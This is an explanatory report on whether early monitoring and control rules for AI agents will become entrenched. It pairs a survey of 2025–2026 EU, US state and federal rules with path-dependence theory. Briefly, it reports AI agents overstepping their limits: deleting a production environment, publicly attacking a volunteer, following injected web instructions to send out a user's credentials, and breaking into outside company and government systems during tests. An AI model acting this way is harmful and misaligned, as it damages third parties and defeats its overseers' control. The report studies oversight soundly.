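# Will early monitoring and control regimes for AI agents become permanent?

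## What oversight of AI agents consists of and what entrenchment would mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting in computer systems or the world. Companies now use agents to write software, process refunds, screen job applicants and pay invoices. Between 2023 and 2026, governments in Europe and the United States wrote their first laws for the most capable AI models, and AI developers adopted their own safety policies. An oversight regime is the full set of rules, technical systems, institutions and company practices that people use to monitor and restrain AI agents.

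People built these regimes early, choosing numbers, deadlines and procedures while the technology was changing from year to year, and some of those choices will stop suiting it. Legislatures and companies may then revise the parts that no longer work, or they may keep them because too much depends on them or because nobody can show that removing them is safe. A control that nobody can remove may waste effort and give false comfort, but if people drop one too easily, they won't have it when the danger comes back.

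### Why overseers want records, approvals and a way to stop

An AI agent takes actions, whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves any action to its user. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) list five traits that set agents apart. An agent breaks a goal into ordered sub-tasks. It uses outside tools such as databases, web browsers and code interpreters, which they regard as the critical difference from a language model on its own. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changes things outside itself (by sending an email or making a payment, for example), and adjusts its plan based on the results. Agents vary in autonomy, from those that ask for confirmation before every action to those that complete a whole task alone.

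A small commercial experiment shows why AI agents are hard to supervise. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts in detail. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that employees wanted and adjusted its stock sensibly. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked, and at one point proposed to deliver goods in person in a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic repeated the test months later with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO". Results improved in its own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, but the failure matters for oversight because it was spread over a month of decisions, and a manager who looked at any one price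 might have noticed nothing wrong.

Other incidents did more damage. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. In February 2026, an agent running on the OpenClaw software wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. In another case, an attacker hid instructions in a web page, and an agent browsing on a user's behalf followed them and sent the user's login credentials to an outside server.

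Each incident illustrates the purpose of a different control. An approval step would have put a person between Kiro and the deletion. If the OpenClaw agent had carried an identity, the volunteer would have known whose agent it was. A log would let an investigator trace the stolen credentials back to the page that contained the instructions, and a stop power would let someone halt an agent that is still running. These controls might not have worked. Gardhouse and Oueslati themselves point out that an agent may take irreversible actions at superhuman speed, in which case a stop comes too late.

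### Seven kinds of feature

A feature is a part of an oversight regime that people could change or remove while leaving the rest in place. The features that exist or are under consideration in December 2026 fall into seven kinds.

A rule's thresholds and definitions determine who and what it covers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the New York State Senate's text. Neither that act nor the European Union's AI Act defines "agent". Nannini and colleagues say the European omission was deliberate, because legislators wanted a definition that would not need updating with every new design. These laws therefore cover agents indirectly, through the model an agent runs on, how a company uses it, or the harm it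 might do. For example, New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control.

Human-approval rules require that a person be able to supervise or decide. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. An agent that asks its user to confirm each purchase applies the same idea on a small scale.

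Logging systems record what an agent did, and identity systems link the agent to someone who can answer for it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers logging for high-risk systems, but European standards bodies were still drafting the technical specifications when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026. The law covers identity less fully. New York will require a disclosure statement naming the company, its larger owners and three contact persons, but the act does not require a list of the agents that the company runs.

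Reporting and audit duties require developers to tell outsiders what has gone wrong or let them check for themselves. Under the RAISE Act, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for an ordinary report, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the state laws with a federal draft. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent third-party audits. Gavin Newsom has also signed California's SB 813, on independent verification, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

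Agencies receive and check developers' submissions and enforce the rules. New York has placed a new office, known as DIGIT, inside its Department of Financial Services. The office was very small in September 2026, when *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time hire. By mid-November, the office had opened registration for developers and the state's attorney general had announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers each pay a proportional share of the cost of administering the RAISE Act.

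Emergency stop powers would let officials order a halt or require a company to build the means for one. California has gone furthest toward giving the state such a power, but it is still only a recommendation. In a September 2026 executive order, Newsom asked experts to consider a "kill switch" but did not require one, CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The recommendations that followed in November would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

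The last kind is companies' own commitments. The main example is the frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. New York's legislators noted in the RAISE Act's findings that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. The act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The company still writes the contents, so a voluntary commitment can become a legal requirement with little change in wording. The distinction between promises and laws is therefore less firm than the sorting into seven kinds suggests.

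### What is binding, voluntary and proposed

The EU AI Act is binding law and entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for providers of the largest general-purpose models already apply. Gardhouse and colleagues note that in 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which include the articles on logging and human oversight, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

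The US states of California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Only California's law, SB 53, is in force. It took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

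Several arrangements are voluntary. One is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, although it gives detailed guidance on meeting mandatory duties. Another is the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of commitments by AI companies. A third is the federal programme, created by a June 2026 executive order, that lets developers share models with the government before release.

California's shutdown power is a proposal, and so is the companion idea of capping recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Congress had been slow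 with such bills, and by mid-September none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Much of the regime has therefore not yet taken effect, so there is little direct evidence of how these rules change over time. Most of the evidence has to come from older regimes in other fields.

### Telling an entrenched rule from a lasting one

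Fit is how well a feature serves its stated purpose, given the technology and risks of the day. New York's legislators, for example, wrote that incident reports exist so that public authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The state's 72-hour reporting deadline can be judged in any later year by whether a report that arrives after three days still serves that purpose.

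Entrenchment is the persistence of a feature because removing it is expensive, difficult or blocked, whether or not it still fits. While a rule still fits, people would keep it anyway, so an observer cannot tell whether these obstacles are also keeping it in place. Entrenchment can therefore be identified only when a feature has persisted and no longer fits. The table applies these two conditions to the 72-hour deadline, showing the four possible combinations in an imagined 2036.

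| | The deadline still fits | The deadline no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| **The deadline is still law** | Officials get reports in time to act on them. The rule has lasted and works. | Agents do their damage in minutes and the reports come too late to help. Possible entrenchment. |
| **The deadline is gone** | Legislators dropped a rule that officials were still using. A useful control is lost. | Legislators replaced it with automatic alerts. An ordinary correction. |

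Someone who knew only the deadline's age couldn't tell the two cases in the upper row apart. Cars have been required to have brakes for a very long time, and the continuing need for brakes is enough to explain why. So the number of AI rules from 2026 that survive to 2036 would be weak evidence of entrenchment on its own.

The case marked "possible entrenchment" is also inconclusive, because legislators may not have noticed the problem yet or may still be fixing it. Establishing the cause requires finding out who tried to change the feature, what they would have lost by changing it, and what stopped them.

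Fit is also open to dispute, as the EU AI Act already shows. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the act is based on the assumption that systems have clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for the people responsible, and that this assumption becomes brittle when agents act and adapt by themselves. Nannini and colleagues are more favourable. They argue that an agent meets every element of the act's definition of an AI system and that the framework addresses the main risks in principle, but they conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the act's requirements. Whether that is a misfit depends on the purpose of the rules. Keeping such agents out of hiring decisions may be exactly right if the purpose is to protect safety and fundamental rights, but it looks like an obstacle if the purpose is to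 support innovation. The act has both aims, so there is probably no single verdict on its fit.

"Permanent" is a much stronger word than "hard to change". One can estimate how hard a rule is to change from who must agree and how long they take. A large developer in New York can rewrite its own framework at will, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. DIGIT can adopt a regulation accepting a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's, and must revoke the regulation if the federal rule ceases to qualify. The 10^26 figure is in the statute, so changing it takes an act of the legislature. An EU regulation is harder still to amend because the Parliament and the Council must both agree, yet they moved the high-risk dates within two years of the act's entry into force. Calling a rule permanent is a claim about all later time, which three years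 of AI rules cannot support. It is easier to estimate how long a feature would last after it stopped being suitable, and what it would take to remove it.

Some parts of a law may become entrenched while others do not. The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature first passed it in 2025, combined the 10^26 figure with a $100 million threshold for spending on computing, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiations, Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The legislature then repealed the original text and replaced it with a new article that kept the 10^26 figure but used a revenue test instead of the spending test. In California, Newsom vetoed a whole bill in 2024, and two years later one part of it, the kill switch, came back without the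 rest, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

A feature can even outlast the law that contains it. In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows that the draft would put most of the states' duties into federal law, including incident reporting, but with California's 15-day deadline instead of New York's 72 hours. It leaves out the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require. If Congress passed such a text, New York's reporting duty would continue under federal law with the longer deadline, but its ownership filing would probably lapse for as long as the federal bar lasted.

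## How early choices reinforce themselves

A rule that legislators could easily have written differently may be hard to change a few years later because companies have built systems around it, officials have learned to apply it and other legislatures have copied it. Social scientists explain this with the theory of path dependence. A process is path-dependent if earlier events change the likelihood of later outcomes, so that the order of events matters. Economists developed the theory in the 1980s to explain why markets settle on some technologies and abandon others, and political scientists later applied it to laws and institutions.

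### The typewriter keyboard

The standard example of an early choice that reinforced itself is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to a mechanical fault in a typewriter that Christopher Sholes applied to patent in 1867. The typebars jammed when the typist hit keys in quick succession, and the typist could not see the result because the bars struck the underside of the carriage. Sholes spent six years improving the machine, rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. One of their changes let a salesman type "TYPE WRITER" using only the top row.

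QWERTY's early lead was tiny. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival inventors were already building typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some of these rivals used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters, enough to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

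David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was now worth most to an employer who could find typists trained on its layout, a condition David calls technical interrelatedness. He also points to economies of scale, since each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful and each new machine made the skill more valuable. The investment was nearly irreversible for typists, who could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so they adapted to the typists. David concludes that the industry standardised too early and on the wrong system. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of work.

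### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, a simple probability model, shows how a small early lead can last. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) uses this model to introduce increasing returns, where each adoption of an option makes the next adoption more attractive.

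The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. After a second red, the third draw is red with probability 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 for three heads in a row from a fair coin. After three reds, the fourth draw is red with probability 4/5, while the coin's fourth toss is still heads with probability 1/2.

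After those three draws, the urn holds four red balls and one black, and the expected long-run share of red is also 4/5. The next draw raises the red share to 5/6 with probability 4/5, or lowers it to 4/6 with probability 1/5. The average of the two is 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5, the current share. The same is true at every later step, so the best forecast of the final share is always the current one. This forecast is an average, and red still ends up with less than half in one run out of sixteen.

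Later draws have far less effect. If the urn held 500 balls of each colour, three reds in a row would raise the red share only from 50% to about 50.15%. An observer can therefore predict before the first draw that the share will settle, but not where, since every final share is equally likely.

### When one option takes nearly everything

Both colours usually keep a substantial share in the Pólya urn, because the chance of drawing a colour only matches its current share. If the chance rises faster than the share, one colour can take over. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance events can lock an economy into one technology even if it is not the best one. The working paper behind that article, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), explains the mechanism using two kinds of buyer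 with opposite tastes.

Suppose, for example, that one kind of buyer values technology A at 10 and technology B at 6, and another kind values them the other way round. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone. Buyers arrive in random order, half of them of each kind, and at first they all buy their favourite. But once B is five adopters ahead, its lead gives it an extra 5 over A, so even a buyer who prefers A gets more from B (6 + 5 = 11, against 10). From then on everyone buys B. Until then, the lead moves up or down by one at random with each purchase, so one technology is certain to get five ahead eventually. With these numbers it takes 25 purchases on average.

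If each adopter added 2 instead of 1, a lead of three would be enough and the average would fall to nine purchases. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a dissertation on the light-water nuclear reactor, also found in simulations that the stronger the benefits of learning from use, the sooner the market locked in and the more often it locked in to an inferior technology.

A small subsidy can decide the outcome early in Arthur's model, but it has no effect once one technology is far enough ahead. Lock-in is not inevitable, because two technologies can share a market indefinitely if the benefit of extra adopters levels off. Arthur thought the most common real case was less dramatic. People adopt a technology that suits their conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British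 railways. This case is the closest to entrenchment in AI oversight because it does not require anyone to have made a mistake at the start.

### Copying an oversight rule

For AI rules, each ball represents a jurisdiction or company that has adopted some version of a rule, and the ball's colour represents the version. A draw represents the next legislature or company choosing which version to copy. That adopter then becomes a model for others, which corresponds to adding a ball of the same colour. For example, California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and New York's 72-hour deadline are two colours, and the draft federal bill that uses 15 days would add a ball of California's colour if Congress passed it.

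The comparison to drawing balls from an urn has limits. Legislators read the rules before copying them, and a law has more influence if many developers work in the state that passed it. A legislature can also repeal its law, and Congress could override all the state laws at once. But only three US states have enacted frontier AI laws, so the process is still in its early stages, when chance matters most and forecasts are least reliable.

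Some features of these regimes will reinforce themselves more strongly than others. Pierson borrows Arthur's four conditions that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and a tendency to choose what one expects others to choose. A common format for AI agents' logs would probably meet all four. For example, an investigator tracing an agent through several companies' systems needs compatible logs. Reporting deadlines need much less coordination, because a company can meet a different one in each state. One log format might therefore drive out the rest, as in Arthur's model, while different deadlines coexist for decades.

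The same process may occur within agencies. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) likens an organisation's communication channels and codes to long-lived capital equipment. An agency that has sorted years of incident reports into one set of categories would have to retrain its staff and perhaps reclassify its old records to adopt another.

Early events can also have large effects without reinforcing themselves. *Path dependency and contingency (2012)* quotes a 2000 article in which the sociologist James Mahoney distinguished two kinds of sequence. In a self-reinforcing sequence, an institution forms and then reproduces itself, while in a reactive sequence, each event provokes the next, and the chain can lead away from where it began. State AI laws may have started a reactive sequence, since members of Congress responded with the draft bill that would suspend enforcement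 of some of them. If the bill passed, the state laws would have greatly influenced federal law without lasting in their original form.

### The objection that markets correct their mistakes

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that history matters but deny that it often traps people in bad choices. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence, each a stronger claim than the last. All three could apply to a log format that a state requires in 2026.

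- **First degree:** the early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Another format would have worked equally well, and the state keeps the one it chose.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out badly and is costly to reverse, but nobody could have known better at the time. New kinds of agent make the format nearly useless in 2030, which no engineer had foreseen.
- **Third degree:** a better outcome was within reach, and people failed to take it. Engineers had shown officials a better format that was worth the cost of switching, and officials kept the old one.

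Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as a real inefficiency, because it is the only one someone could have remedied. They argue it is rare in markets, since anyone who notices such an error can profit by correcting it. For example, the owner of a patent on a better keyboard could sell the first machines at a loss, pay for typists' training and recover the money later, and investors would have good reason to fund this.

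This makes the keyboard story look weaker. If retraining a typist had paid for itself in ten days, almost any employer should have been willing to do it. David argued that employers had little incentive to pay for retraining because typists could take their new skill to another firm. That might explain why a firm would refuse to fund a year of training, but hardly why it would pass up a return within two weeks. More likely, the Dvorak layout had a much smaller advantage than the Navy's figures suggested. Liebowitz and Margolis challenged the evidence in their article "The Fable of the Keys", as they recall in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013).

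Later research has not settled the dispute. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets and found no cases, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay used probability calculations to test several supposed myths about QWERTY and found strong support for David and Arthur. Kay's tests concern the layout's origins and evolution, not how much faster people could type on a rival layout.

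The history of railway gauges suggests a position between the two sides. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's book on the subject. The reviewer found that railway builders lacked the perfect foresight that an extreme version of the critique would require. But they understood that early adoption encourages further adoption, and they tried to use this to lock in their preferred gauge. AI companies could do the same by promoting their own safety frameworks as models for legislation.

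### Why politics may correct them less well

Pierson has two main replies to Liebowitz and Margolis. He first objects to their dismissal of second-degree path dependence. A policymaker who could not have known better may be blameless, but anyone explaining the outcome still has to account for this kind of path dependence. It may also be the most relevant kind for AI agents, since legislators are writing rules for a technology they cannot forecast. Even if a log format is the best choice in 2026, it may be useless in 2036.

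His more important reply is that the profit motive does not correct mistakes in politics. An inventor with a better product needs only financial backing and customers, but a legislator with a better reporting rule needs a majority and cannot sell the improvement. Citizens and companies must follow a law even if they dislike it, and no competing legislature can take over a badly governed state. Laws also have no price that would show when they have stopped working. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, do not rule out this reply. They claim that inferior lock-in lacks empirical support in private markets, but say that less is known about other settings.

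Politicians also have reasons to delay changes they know would help. They must bear the switching cost (what is spent or risked to replace one arrangement with another) immediately, but most of the benefit may come under a successor. Pierson cites David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who refused in 1981 to spend political capital on a Social Security shortfall that somebody else would face in 2010. Some legislators deliberately make their policies hard for the next government to repeal. A policy may also create groups that defend it, an effect known as policy feedback.

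Pierson's evidence that self-reinforcing processes are common is less convincing than his argument. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had enrolled more than 1% of the population at some point, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least fifty years. Pierson attributes this to positive feedback, but an association can also last because people still want what it offers.

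Pierson also concedes an exception when a government orders everyone to switch at the same time, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. He calls this a modest case, because the switching costs were low and the main difficulty was getting people to move together. But the same difficulty keeps a market on an inferior standard when each user is waiting for the others. A legislature could therefore replace a common log format more easily than the companies could by themselves, provided that new equipment was cheap and legislators could see that the old format was failing.

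### Telling path dependence from persistence

Researchers can easily mistake persistence for path dependence. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* argues that they diagnose it in too many institutions because they use the term loosely. Suppose that in 2036 several states still require the log format they adopted ten years earlier. There are three possible explanations, each with different predictions: early adoption may have reinforced itself, the format may still be the best one, or the laws may have been hard to amend from the start.

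| Evidence | Early adoption reinforced itself | The format still fits | The laws were always hard to amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of changing the format** | It rose as more states and companies adopted the format. | It may be high or low, since nobody wants to change. | It was about as high in the first year as it is now. |
| **States that started with another format** | They kept their own, or gave it up once the more common one pulled ahead. | They switched because the common format worked better. | They kept their own if their laws were equally hard to amend. |
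| **A state choosing a format for the first time** | It copies its neighbours for compatibility, even if its engineers prefer another. | It chooses the same format because its engineers prefer it. | It chooses whatever its engineers prefer. |

The last row is especially useful because a newcomer has no old systems to replace and no old law to repeal. If it still adopts a format that its engineers consider inferior, the reason is probably that many others already use it. Timing also provides evidence, because in a self-reinforcing process a lobbying campaign or major incident should have more influence in the first year than an equally large one in the tenth.

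An investigator would also have to rule out a constant cause. If one industry group had been strong enough to get the same format in every state, whatever the first state did, the order of events would not have mattered. Mahoney's definition of path dependence is stricter and requires an early event that prior conditions cannot explain. Pierson's requires only that each step makes the next one in the same direction more likely. A format that officials chose for sound engineering reasons could therefore be path-dependent by Pierson's definition but not by Mahoney's.

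### Lock-in in writing on AI governance

Writers on AI governance have often used path dependence as a reason to act early, but they have rarely tested it. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argues that the first AI institutions will constrain or speed up later policy. She reasons, plausibly, that governments facing an unexpected change tend to use existing institutions and legal texts because building new ones takes longer. But she relies on general research about institutions for the claim that they are hard to change once they exist. Few AI agencies existed when she was writing, so she had little opportunity to test the claim on them.

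*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies Pierson's work to AI and compares early decisions about AI with Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a conflict over railway gauges. It uses the term "foundational imprints" for technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces. One example is that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, which is consistent with China's content rules. This suggests that rules affect how models behave while they are in force. Showing lock-in would require evidence that the refusals continued after the rules changed, or that developers had found them hard to remove. Jedlička expects public resistance to redirect or reverse some developments in AI, so he does not treat early choices as final.

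The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and lose it as they commit money and habits to it. Partly because of this argument, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) focuses on early hearings. It analyses six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most of the witnesses represented the technology industry. The study shows who took part in the early debate, but finding out whether their influence lasted would require comparing these hearings with later hearings and laws.

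AI rules have so far been fairly easy to change. New York rewrote the RAISE Act, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. These revisions are evidence that the first version of a rule is not fixed from the day it passes. They are weaker evidence against path dependence, under which rules should also be easier to change before companies have had to comply. An attempt to change a duty that companies had been meeting for several years would be a better test. In the United States, California's SB 53 may provide the first such case because it is already in force.

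## Whether 2025 and 2026 were a critical juncture

If early rules reinforce themselves, the period in which governments choose them matters more than the years that follow. Political scientists call a short period a critical juncture if unusually many outcomes are possible and the choice made has lasting effects. Between July 2025 and December 2026, the US Senate refused to suspend state AI laws, AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests, and voters replaced the majority in both houses of Congress. Whether this was a critical juncture for AI oversight depends on what people could have chosen at each point, what they chose, and how long the results last.

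### What makes a juncture critical

Collier and Collier (1991), in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, define critical junctures as periods of significant change that typically take a different form in each country and that scholars expect to leave different legacies. They studied the first sustained attempts by eight Latin American states to support and shape an organised labour movement. Some governments controlled workers under authoritarian rule while others mobilised them, which led to lasting differences in the ties between unions and political parties (Collier and Munck 2017, *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*). An investigator using this framework describes the conditions before the juncture, identifies the crisis that set it off, traces how the new arrangement formed and sustained itself, and asks when its legacy ended. Collier and Collier hold that every legacy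 ends at some point, so on their view even a genuine critical juncture would not make AI rules permanent.

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a period as critical if people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome during it than before or after it. The period must also be short compared with the process it starts. A decade could be a juncture for an outcome that appears a century later, but not for one that appears the following year.

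Capoccia and Kelemen also doubt that Arthur's models of small chance events suit politics. Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers settle by accident on one side of the road. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Europe rulers often chose the side. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French practice to much of the continent. A researcher studying a juncture should therefore look for the few people with the power to decide and ask what else they could have done.

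Scholars disagree about whether a critical juncture has to produce change. Capoccia and Kelemen include cases in which people seriously considered a plausible change and then returned to the old arrangement. They call these near misses, and warn that researchers who study only successful reforms will draw biased conclusions. Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman (2024), in *Experiments About Institutions*, cite the revolutions of 1848, which the historian Trevelyan called "the turning point at which modern history failed to turn". Collier and Munck use a stricter rule, "no legacy, no critical juncture", which excludes near misses.

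*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009) divides the causes of such a juncture into two kinds. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints on choice, and productive conditions determine what people do with that freedom. For example, an alarming incident might make an AI law possible, but its content would depend on who controlled the legislature.

### The moratorium vote of July 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senators discussed a five-year version, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Despite the margin, a different outcome had been possible a few days earlier. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it only after the compromise had failed.

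The vote against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws placed no duty on any AI company, but it left the states free to legislate, and California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws before the year ended. The two states would have had little reason to pass these laws under the moratorium. A moratorium is still possible, because the draft Great American AI Act would bring back a shorter and narrower one.

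### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their agents had also hacked companies (International Bar Association, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). On 18 September, Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Further disclosures that month revealed a fourth incident at Anthropic and showed that OpenAI agents had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

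In response, OpenAI promised stricter requirements and more isolated test environments. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that monitors a model's actions and blocks apparent attempts to escape. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. No law required these pauses, and each company could end its own.

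Governments had stronger options. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Since August, EU regulators had been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission also sent its first formal requests for information, about security and independent testing. But Soares found legal experts divided over whether these powers cover models still in testing, as the models were when the incidents happened. The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models interacted with the software service RubyGems. The incidents therefore raised questions about how to enforce an existing law in the EU and whether to have a federal law at all in the United States.

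### The Accord and the blocked bills

By mid-September, members of Congress had made several quite different proposals, which Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes. The Great American AI Act would require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to run a testing programme for advanced AI. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy's bill would also require a kill switch but leave control of it to the companies, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.

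None of these became law. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies could regulate themselves. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Such attempts normally need unanimous consent, so a single objection can stop them. The failures are therefore weak evidence of whether a majority would have voted for either bill.

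On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The layers are internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors, and an independent committee to review the findings. Trump described the Accord as "morally binding". It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations" but does not commit the government to any.

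On 3 December, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies may therefore hire auditors a month before those standards exist, which would give the first auditors considerable influence over what an audit involves.

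California had already passed binding laws in September. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, AB 1405, which provides for a register of AI auditors, and the No Robo Bosses Act, which prohibits employers from leaving decisions on discipline and dismissal to AI alone. By October, outside scrutiny of AI in the United States rested partly on state law and partly on the companies' promises to the president.

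### The November midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Voters could instead have kept the Republican majorities, which had left AI safety to the companies. AI was rarely the main campaign issue, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though without ending the differences between state laws. The elections changed who will write federal law, but they too imposed no binding rules on AI developers.

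It did change who can decide, because Democratic leaders will control which bills reach a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, has praised the work of Lori Trahan, whose draft bill would override some state laws. Democrats will therefore have to settle their own disagreement before they face Trump, who can veto any bill they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

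### Three separate decisions

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a critical juncture is always specific to a particular institution. An upheaval that transforms one set of rules may leave another unchanged. The events of 2025 and 2026 therefore look different depending on whose rules are being considered.

| | US Congress | US states | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Were more options open than before?** | Yes. Proposals ranged from self-regulation to government shutdown orders. | Yes, once the Senate had removed the moratorium. | There is little sign of it. The Commission said it already had the rules it needed. |
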